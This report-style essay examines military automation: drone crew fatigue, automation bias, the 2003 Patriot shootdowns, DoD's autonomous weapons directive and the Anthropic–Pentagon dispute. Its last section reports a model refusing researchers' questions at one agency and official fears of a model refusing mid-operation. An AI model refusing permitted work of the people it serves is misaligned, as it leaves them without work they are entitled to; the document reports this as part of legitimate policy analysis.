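Even the small share of jobs at the controls is hard to fill. A Predator or its successor, the Reaper, needs a pilot and a sensor operator, who works the cameras. Filling both seats around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, which is more than eight people on 40-hour weeks, before leave and training. The Air Force also keeps separate crews overseas for takeoff and landing.

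*Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, traced the shortage to growing demand. The Air Force flew 33 round-the-clock patrols in 2008 and 60 in 2015. It had 908 pilots for 1,168 funded posts in August 2015 and 1,320 for 1,652 in September 2019, so the gap narrowed only from 22 to 20 per cent. The gap for sensor operators grew from under 10 per cent in fiscal 2016 to 28 per cent. There may also have been too few posts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO* (2014), a news report on an earlier audit, quotes the auditors' finding that the Air Force's staffing levels "did not account for all tasks these units complete".

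In May 2025, the Air Force named Beale Air Force Base in California as the likely home of the first unit of collaborative combat aircraft, its newest drones. It said it expected the fleet to need substantially fewer airmen than a fighter fleet because the drones would not have to fly many practice sorties. Planners had hoped for the same saving in 2001, but it is more plausible now because software flies these aircraft and the pilot who directs them is already in the air. Nobody will know whether the saving is real until the unit has operated for a while, and the Predator's staff grew mainly after commanders found out how useful it was.

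### Where the dull work went

The Office of the Secretary of Defense argued in 2005 that machines suit dull missions because they stay alert, but the people who operate and watch them get tired. In 2019 GAO held 14 focus groups with 105 Reaper pilots and sensor operators at three bases. Participants in 12 of the groups said it was hard to get enough sleep, and participants in all 14 said it was hard to stay fit. "I feel perpetually tired," one said. Another described an informal survey in which people who worked night shifts for months slept three or four hours and then flew combat missions for 8 to 12 hours.

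Much of the fatigue came from the shift schedule. Crews changed shifts every five to eight weeks, too often for their bodies to adjust, according to the health team at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. On weekends, people on the midnight shift had to choose between keeping their sleeping hours and seeing their families.

The work could also be distressing. Participants in 13 groups said that witnessing or causing violence had harmed people psychologically. One explained that a fighter drops its bombs and leaves, while a drone crew may watch the same place for 20 hours and then has to assess the damage, including the bodies. Participants in 10 groups said that some crew members had not understood at first that the job involved killing.

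These counts are of groups that raised a problem, so they don't show how many people had it, and GAO cautioned that they don't represent the whole force. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues at the Air Force's school of aerospace medicine surveyed 1,094 drone operators for a paper published in 2014. About 11 per cent reported high distress, and under 2 per cent reported severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The operators mainly blamed short staffing, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours. A second paper by the same group, using a different threshold, reported post-traumatic symptoms in 4.3 per cent of 1,084 operators, compared with 10 to 18 per cent of troops returning from deployment.

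Medical records suggest that drone pilots have mental health problems about as often as pilots of crewed aircraft. In 2013 Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared 709 drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. About 8 per cent of the drone pilots and 6 per cent of the others had received a mental health diagnosis or counselling, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and previous problems. Records probably understate distress in both groups, because a pilot who reports it risks losing permission to fly.

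On this evidence, the most common problem among drone crews is fatigue from shift work in understaffed units, and the popular belief that trauma is widespread among them is wrong. The dull work has moved from the B-2's cockpit to a control station in Nevada and to the desks of the analysts who watch the video. Nobody has to stay awake for 30 hours any more, but round-the-clock surveillance still requires someone's attention for all 24 hours, and more than one person now does the watching.

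### Bainbridge's ironies

More automation can make the remaining work harder. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, explained why in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

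Each of these jobs is harder than it looks. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has only monitored a process for years may be a novice again when the machine fails, which is when the operator needs the most skill. An operator who has only been watching must also work out what has just happened and what is likely to come next, perhaps in seconds, while one who had been controlling the process would already know. And if designers chose the computer because it decides faster or better than a person, the person cannot check each of its decisions in real time.

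Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She also warned that the first people to supervise a machine rely on skills they learned by doing the job by hand, which later generations won't have.

The Air Force's drone pilots are going through this change. In December 2013 only 18 per cent of them had trained specifically to fly drones, and most of the rest came from crewed aircraft. Six years later 64 per cent were specialists. It is hard to tell what the Air Force has lost as a result, if anything. Reaper pilots still do a good deal by hand, and GAO did not compare the two groups' performance. Some of a fighter pilot's habits may even be a hindrance when flying a drone.

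Investment in training fell short. The Air Force had based the number of instructors at its main Reaper school on a 2009 course of 49 training days, but the course had since grown to 83. Even by that outdated standard, in September 2019 the school had filled 110 of its 147 pilot instructor positions and 82 of its 141 sensor instructor positions. It coped by suspending about 15 per cent of the training.

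### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge's claim about monitoring rested on research from the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps and report when it made a double step. They missed about one double step in six in the first half hour and about one in four over the rest of the two-hour watch. Bainbridge concluded that even a motivated person can't effectively watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour.

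Watching a pointer on a dial is duller than watching most military screens, so the figures may not apply exactly. Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, and colleagues at MIT ran a test closer to military work, in which 30 people each supervised simulated drones for four hours with little to do. The best performer paid the most attention. The next best still did well, though they were distracted about 30 per cent of the time by things like phones, books and snacks. The results suggest that some distraction is harmless, and that people who can concentrate for four hours on almost nothing are too rare to staff a round-the-clock patrol.

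Drawing on other research, the National Academies committee similarly concluded that people should be in charge of a human-machine team for practical as well as legal reasons, because they work more effectively when they are highly engaged. The Defense Science Board's plan for one operator to manage several aircraft would require fewer people, but those who remained would do more of the kind of work Bainbridge described. The board's task force itself warned against treating machines as simple substitutes for people.

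### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar and computer track and classify objects, and its crew can approve each shot or let the system fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces the accidents to a combination of human and machine failures, including a practice of defaulting to automatic settings.

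The British Ministry of Defence held an inquiry into the first. On 23 March a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. An aircraft normally identifies itself by answering a coded radio query, but the Tornado's equipment had probably failed, and its two crewmen may not have known this. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its headquarters only by radio, through another battery, and had no wider picture of the aircraft around it.

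The computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading for the battery. The classification rules were broad because they covered such missiles worldwide, not just those that Iraq might have had. The crew sent the coded query and got no answer, but it had loaded only one of the two kinds of code. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. It also found that the crew had been trained on generic threats but not on how to recognise a false alarm.

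The next day an American F-16 pilot, believing an enemy radar was tracking him, fired at a Patriot's radar and damaged it. Nobody was hurt.

On 2 April a Patriot system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the Army had by then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to act before anything could fire. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without meaning to order a shot. The system was still set to fire automatically, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

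A person took part in both shootdowns. The crew approved the shot at the Tornado, and someone gave the order that let the automatic system fire at White. In practice, neither had an independent way to tell that the computer was wrong, and they had little time to look for one.

In January 2005, a Defense Science Board task force that reviewed the Patriot's performance found that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited the heavy missile attacks the designers had expected. In Iraq, Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so friendly objects outnumbered hostile ones by more than 4,000 to one. The task force wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

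The opposite mistake, disregarding a machine that is right, can kill more people. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Navy investigators found that the ship's combat system had recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported it descending as if to attack. The frightened crew acted on those mistaken reports instead of the system's correct data.

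### Testing whom people believe

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice, as in the Tornado shootdown. The *Vincennes* crew instead relied too little on the machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

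In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simple simulator and respond to events on its gauges. Students with only the gauges caught 97 per cent of the events. Students with both the gauges and a computer aid caught about 59 per cent of the events the aid missed. When the gauges contradicted the aid's advice, students followed the advice about two thirds of the time.

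In a 2024 journal article, Horowitz and Kahn tested the bias on a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decided whether a drawing showed a friendly or an enemy aircraft, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds they had ten real ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to look and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answers. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

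People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. After advice from the algorithm, those with the least background in AI changed their answers 20 per cent of the time, those in the middle 25 per cent and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. People who had done well when practising also changed their answers less often.

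The curve measures how often people changed their minds, including when they switched to a correct answer, so its peak may not mark the worst decisions. The respondents also identified only about 53 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared the results with those of 702 members of the earlier public sample who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice, cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public group in 9 per cent. These rates are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. In trials where the advice was wrong,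 the chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public group, after adjusting for factors such as age and practice scores.

Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested, and whether it was a person or a program made little difference. Trusting such a source more is sensible if the description is accurate, but in the experiment the source described as well tested was no more likely to be right.

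Kahn and colleagues found that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concluded that training does less to reduce aversion than bias. The 45 per cent figure looks too high. They say they counted only trials in which the algorithm contradicted the person's first answer. But 702 people with five easier rounds each, and advice from an algorithm in four of nine conditions, would produce about 1,560 trials whether or not the algorithm disagreed. The table has 1,592, so it probably includes trials in which the algorithm agreed with the person. Anyone who identified the aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the algorithm and kept it would then count as rejecting correct advice.

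The result on bias is more solid but doesn't prove that military training works. The cadets had scored 77 per cent in practice, compared with the public's 52, and took the test three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Those who did were rested students at a computer with no lives at stake, and the test could not measure errors of omission.

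### One hostile vehicle in 10,000

A reviewer with perfect attitudes toward AI would still have trouble when the thing to be found is very rare. Suppose a drone watches a city where 10,000 vehicles pass in a day and only one is hostile. Software much like Maven's marks suspicious vehicles for a person to check. It catches 99 per cent of hostile vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. On an average day it produces this:

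| | Vehicles | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 99.99 | 9,899.01 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100.98 | 9,899.02 |

Only about one alarm in a hundred is real, although one could fairly call the software 99 per cent accurate. A reviewer who hears that description may assume that each flagged vehicle is 99 per cent likely to be hostile, when the actual likelihood is about 1 per cent.

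At two minutes per alarm, checking them all takes more than three hours. A reviewer who is right about 95 per cent of the vehicles, which would be good work, will confirm the hostile one on most days, along with five harmless ones. So about five in six of the vehicles that the software flags and the reviewer confirms as hostile are harmless. To bring that share down to half, the reviewer could misjudge no more than one harmless vehicle in a hundred. The software has already flagged these harmless vehicles as hostile, and they may well look hostile to a person too.

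The reviewer will also learn that nearly every alarm is false. Dismissing all of them without looking would be correct about 99 per cent of the time. Most people wouldn't do that deliberately, but even people who are trying to find a target miss it more often when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. The hostile vehicle is about that rare among the alarms. If the reviewer misses 30 per cent of the hostile vehicles the software flags, the two together will catch the vehicle on about 69 days in 100.

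Software improvements help most when they reduce false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless vehicle in a thousand, there would be about ten false alarms a day and one real one, and the reviewer could study each properly. Catching 100 per cent of hostile vehicles instead of 99 would barely change the reviewer's work. The setting matters as much as the software. If 100 of the 10,000 vehicles were hostile, half the alarms would be real even if the software wrongly flagged one harmless vehicle in a hundred. A system that did well against an armoured column could therefore overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms in a city.

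The Patriots had a similar problem in 2003. They engaged nine real missiles and mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, so two of their eleven targets were friendly. The two mistakes were a tiny share of the 41,000 sorties flown.

### What helps

Kahn and colleagues favour training as the remedy, and the cadets' results are encouraging, but the older evidence is mixed. In 2000 Skitka's group found that teaching people about automation bias reduced their errors of commission but not their errors of omission. Crews of two made as many errors as people working alone, which suggests that requiring a second signature may not catch the first person's mistake. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent it.

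The kind of training probably matters. In an earlier experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that people who had seen an aid fail during training checked it more carefully afterwards. The Patriot crew had practised recognising threats but not false alarms, so exercises could include friendly aircraft that the computer misclassifies. Supervisors could also put test vehicles into a reviewer's queue, much as some airport scanners insert pictures of weapons into images of luggage. Reviewers would then see targets more often, and supervisors could measure how many they miss.

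The evidence on interface design is somewhat better. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs make people verify the machine's output. One such design makes people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In a 2021 experiment with about 200 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs like this reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but users liked them least.

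In the experiments by Horowitz and Kahn and by the West Point researchers, everyone identified the aircraft before hearing any advice, which was a safeguard against automation bias. An analyst using Maven sees the software's box and label first, so automation bias could be more common in that work than in the experiments. The department could test this by hiding the label from half its analysts for a week, though doing so would slow a process it wants to speed up.

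A display could also show how many of the day's alarms have been real, instead of a score for the software's confidence. Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors problems like the one about the vehicles, but about a patient who tests positive for a rare disease. The doctors reasoned correctly in 10 per cent of cases when they saw the information as probabilities. That rose to 46 per cent when they saw it as counts of people, which still left more than half the answers wrong.

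Limits on workload have strong evidence but cost the most. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their early performance for the whole session. In 2017, the Air Force approved a policy to let whole drone units alternate between combat and training, and planned to implement it fully by 2024. It also promised shift rotations of four to six months, but the squadrons that GAO visited were still changing shifts every five to eight weeks.

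The rules on rest depend on crews reporting their own tiredness. Health officials at one base told GAO that crew members often don't report it accurately. Members of one focus group agreed, saying they didn't want to leave their shift to somebody else in the squadron. Mackworth's schedule would roughly double the number of people needed at the screens, but in September 2019 the Air Force had 919 sensor operators for 1,277 posts.

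## Which decisions must stay with people when force is used?

A ship's captain decides whether the ship fires, even if every gunner on board is a better shot, because the captain has the authority and will answer for the result. This kind of judgement is separate from skill. If software became better than any officer at telling a missile from an airliner, someone would still have to decide when it may shoot and take responsibility for its mistakes.

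The department's main rule on this is Directive 3000.09. Then-Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The department revised it in January 2023, and an official quoted by DoD ManTech called the new version "a clarification, not a major change".

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) divides weapons by who picks the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific group of targets that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but all tanks of a certain model do not, so a missile sent to find and destroy any tank of that model would be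 autonomous.

Designers of both kinds of weapon must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by commanders and operators. CNAS (2023), the think tank that Work once led, noted that the wording had not changed since 2012 and that American diplomats had made it central to their position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. Neither version defines the phrase. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify it, and the Arms Control Association made the same complaint.

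The surrounding rules make the phrase somewhat more specific. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Its controls must show what the operator has to do, what the machine will do, and how to switch functions on and off. The services must train operators and certify that they can use the weapon properly. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

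All of this is compatible with a weapon that fires without anyone approving the shot. The department expects people to exercise much of their judgement earlier, when they design and test the weapon, train its crew, and decide where and when to switch it on. Requiring a human in the loop would in effect ban the autonomous weapons for which the directive sets up an approval process. The department probably left that requirement out deliberately. Three months before the revision, it promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decisions on using nuclear weapons.

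The best defence of the vague wording is that no single level of judgement suits every weapon. A crew facing sixty incoming missiles can reasonably exercise its judgement by turning on its defence system, but it would be reckless to give the same freedom to a weapon that searches for people in a city. That is a good reason to let the level vary, but it doesn't explain why the department sets no minimum for any kind of weapon, which makes its standard hard to fail.

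### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They check, among other things, the provision for human judgement, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the test results, and the legal review. A weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

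The table applies these rules to examples. The department might classify some of them differently.

| System | What picks the target | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank a gunner has chosen | The gunner | Not needed |
| Ship's missile defences in automatic mode, with a crew able to stop them | The computer | Not needed |
| Kaminski's drone, sent to fire on any aircraft that gives no friendly signal | The drone | Needed |
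| Gun at the sentry post that fires on people by itself | The gun | Needed |
| Army Cyber Command agent that attacks an enemy network | The agent | Outside the directive |
| Sea mine | The mine | Outside the directive |

Most of the exemptions for autonomous weapons cover supervised systems that defend bases, ships, vehicles or drones. All of them apply only when the target is "materiel", or equipment, so the department does treat targeting people as more serious. But an aircraft presumably counts as equipment even with a pilot inside. The Patriot system that was set to fire automatically when it killed Lieutenant White in 2003 would probably be exempt.

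The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text in AGORA, would require the secretary to give notice of such waivers. The directive binds only the department. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, pointed out that it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

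Targeting software such as Maven is the largest gap in the directive. It covers software inside a weapon that points out targets to an operator, but it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and a program that serves a whole headquarters may fall into that category. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. The directive does have testing rules for AI in weapons, although NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that it has none for AI. But an analyst's approval of a target that Maven proposes may matter more than anything the missile's software does afterwards.

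### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). As of early December, the 2023 text was still the latest publicly known version. In July, Tan argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) that the update should tighten the definitions rather than replace them.

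In the memorandum, Trump criticised competitors for using AI with little regard for "appropriate human oversight", but he set no standard of human judgement for American weapons. He made commanders "responsible and accountable" in a passage about free speech, surveillance and privacy, not targeting.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June, describes a new edition of the joint military doctrine for choosing targets, which the Pentagon approved in April without telling the public. Its planners say today's systems have a "human in the loop" who initiates actions, but they foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". They write that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". They acknowledge "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and call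 for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but do not supply any.

When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official said "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may well be current practice for targeting, but neither the directive nor the new doctrine guarantees it.

### The ethical principles for AI

The secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020:

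- Responsible: staff exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI they use.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand how the AI works and can audit it.
- Reliable: each system has defined uses and passes tests for them.
- Governable: people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

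The department made these principles binding for AI in weapons in the 2023 directive, but they have less force elsewhere. In 2021 the department turned them into six tenets covering matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review by GAO, Congress's auditor, told KJZZ in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets are "a memo, right, at the end of the day" and not a department instruction.

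No public order had withdrawn the principles by early December 2026, even though Hegseth's January memorandum put speed ahead of most other concerns. But Trump did not mention them in his June memorandum. He asked for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which overlaps with the last two principles but barely addresses whether staff can understand how a system reached its answer. Since the directive must now be consistent with Trump's memorandum, its new version could drop the reference to the principles.

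### Reasons to keep the decision with a person

In a well-known 2007 paper, "Killer Robots", the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly take the blame for wrongful deaths. He argued that nobody could do so for deaths caused by a truly autonomous weapon, because the programmer could not predict what it would do, the commander could not control it, and a machine cannot meaningfully be punished.

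The usual reply is that the commander who switches the weapon on is responsible, just as a commander who orders an artillery barrage is. This argument works well when the commander was reckless, since a commander who doesn't know what a weapon will do shouldn't use it. The argument is weaker when a careful commander uses a well-tested weapon within its limits and it still kills the wrong people. Keeping a person in the loop doesn't solve this problem either. The Patriot crew approved the shot at the Tornado but had no independent way to tell that the computer was wrong. Accountability requires a person who had the time and information to decide differently, not just someone who pressed a button.

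The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians and to refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The department's lawyers accept that these duties fall on people, not weapons, and Human Rights Watch considers human judgement essential to fulfilling them. An officer deciding whether to attack a bridge has no common unit for comparing its military value with the harm to families living beside it, and the right decision can change within an hour.

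Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a commander can do this weighing beforehand, for a limited place and time. That is plausible for a warship in open sea, where there may be no civilians, but much less plausible for a weapon that searches a town for a day. The department's directive requires limits on time and area, but the commander sets them, with no maximum.

Judgement also involves more than obeying the law. In *Army of None*, Scharre recalls a mission in Afghanistan on which a girl of five or six walked around his sniper team with some goats, evidently scouting for the Taliban. He believes the law of war would have allowed the team to shoot her, but nobody suggested it. A machine that followed the law perfectly might have fired. A programmer could forbid it from attacking children, but would have to anticipate the case.

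The argument from dignity applies however well the machine performs. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine should not have the power of life and death over people because it has no morality and cannot itself die. On this view, the person who kills should at least recognise that the victim is a human being. One objection is that soldiers already kill without this recognition when they fire shells or shoot in fear into a dark doorway. A supporter can answer that a person chose to fire the shell, and that many countries banned anti-personnel mines partly because nobody decides whom they kill. The argument doesn't apply to missile defence, where the targets are usually missiles.

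### Reasons to delegate it

Speed is the strongest argument for delegating decisions to machines. The department already accepts this argument for missile defence, as in Work's example of sixty missiles arriving at once, and few critics object.

Some officials extend the argument for speed to attacks, where it is weaker. The new targeting doctrine came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school next to an Iranian naval base in Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children. Whatever caused the strike, a school doesn't move, so speed can't justify skipping a person's check of such a target. Mobile launchers are a harder case, because they can fire and leave within minutes. Speed also creates a risk if each side's software responds automatically to the other's, because a false alarm could start an exchange of fire before any commander knows about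 it.

A second argument is that AI protects one's own forces. In his June memorandum, Trump listed this first among the benefits of AI, ahead of precise operations that limit harm to civilians. But much of the protection comes from taking people out of the vehicle. A remote operator who chooses the targets is as safe as one who lets the drone choose them, as long as the radio link holds.

When jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator, the drone can stop attacking, continue against targets a person has already chosen, or choose its own. The 2012 version of the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons required designers to ensure that semi-autonomous weapons on drones would not choose their own targets after losing contact. The 2023 version omits this requirement, but a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing contact would count as autonomous and would usually need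 senior approval. Commanders will be tempted to allow such drones in a war with heavy jamming. Limiting drones to targets already chosen would preserve much of their usefulness, but they could not attack an enemy who appears after the link fails.

The third argument is that machines might make fewer mistakes. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, argued in a 2010 paper that a robot needn't protect itself, so it can hold fire when a soldier would shoot first, and that it doesn't get angry or seek revenge. A US Army survey of troops in Iraq gave his argument some support, as only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. The example of the frightened crew of the *Vincennes* also supports it.

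Nobody has yet published a realistic comparison of the errors that people and autonomous weapons make when choosing targets. A realistic test would have to include an enemy who tries to deceive the software. A fault in a program could also appear in a thousand copies at once, whereas a soldier's bad decision usually affects one place.

But if such tests one day showed that machines commit half as many wrongful killings as people do, a government that relied on Sparrow's and Heyns's arguments would be accepting more civilian deaths to keep the decision with a person. The arguments would still stand, but for most weapons that choice would be hard to defend. A sensible answer would be to let machines block shots before letting them start any. A program that blocks fire on aircraft transmitting a civilian code could have prevented the *Vincennes* disaster, and it takes no decision to kill away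 from anyone.

### When force costs less

Planners praised drones in 2005 because losing one does little political damage. Critics see this as a danger because fear of casualties helps stop leaders from starting wars. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that its air campaign in Libya, which included Predator drones, did not amount to "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, the law that limits how long a president may fight without Congress's approval. This argument, which rested partly on the low risk to American forces, weakened a legal check on war.

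Losing a machine instead of a crew can also make restraint easier. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump called off a retaliatory strike after hearing that it might kill 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. If a crew had died, he would have found it much harder to call off the strike. It is therefore uncertain whether uncrewed weapons lead to more wars or fewer, although leaders choose to start small campaigns more often than they have to respond to a loss.

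Most of this applies equally to remotely controlled weapons, but autonomy could also allow a campaign that needs very few people. A leader who wants to bomb a country for a year now needs hundreds of pilots, operators and analysts to cooperate, and some of them may object, resign or talk to Congress. Replacing them with software would remove that check unless somebody designed the software to refuse.

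### Who checks

In October 2026, GAO published a review of how the department oversees responsible AI. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. By April the department had yet to complete 29 of the 64 tasks in its own responsible AI plan. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

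GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after its release. KJZZ added that most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets and that some projects were at an early stage. Finding risks can be a sign of a careful team. Not knowing about monitoring is more worrying, because some faults appear only in use, as with the Maven algorithm that got worse when the weather changed.

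The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing. But officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was reorganising. The office now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who is responsible for developing new technology and is one of the three officials who review autonomous weapons before development. No one in the division is independent of the official whose projects it advises on, even if he does all of these jobs conscientiously.

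GAO's findings concern AI in general and don't show that the senior reviews of weapons are lax. The public can't judge how strict those reviews are, because the department hasn't published a list of the weapons that have passed or failed. There is pressure to review weapons faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September that gives lawyers ten days to review a weapon against drones and requires a signed explanation for any rejected request. This is reasonable for weapons that shoot at small drones, since delay also leads to deaths. It would be a poor model for weapons aimed at people, because an official under a deadline who must justify only refusals will tend to approve.

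### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, a supplier, set one of the clearest limits on delegating force. It would not let the department use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, while the department wanted "unfettered access to Claude across all lawful purposes", according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* dates the company's refusal to February 2026. On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

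"They're definitely supply chain risks to the Department of War," Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November, because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". He said the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in CNBC's own report, and the contract terms would be needed to tell which description is accurate. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said it did not for "war activities".

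In a petition of 13 October, Anthropic argued that letting the designation stand "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary (and others) over all contractors", even without any sign of hostility or bad motive. In the petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company also complained that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires.

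Courts have ruled on each designation separately, with opposite results:

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |
| Why the department acted | To punish the company for speaking out | Because the company refused a contract term |

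Judge Rita Lin in California found that the department had violated the First Amendment by acting "based on a desire to make a public example" of Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit judges did not claim that Anthropic had bad intentions. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that they asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would violate its terms. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate mid-operation. The dissenting judge thought that the law also required malicious intent.

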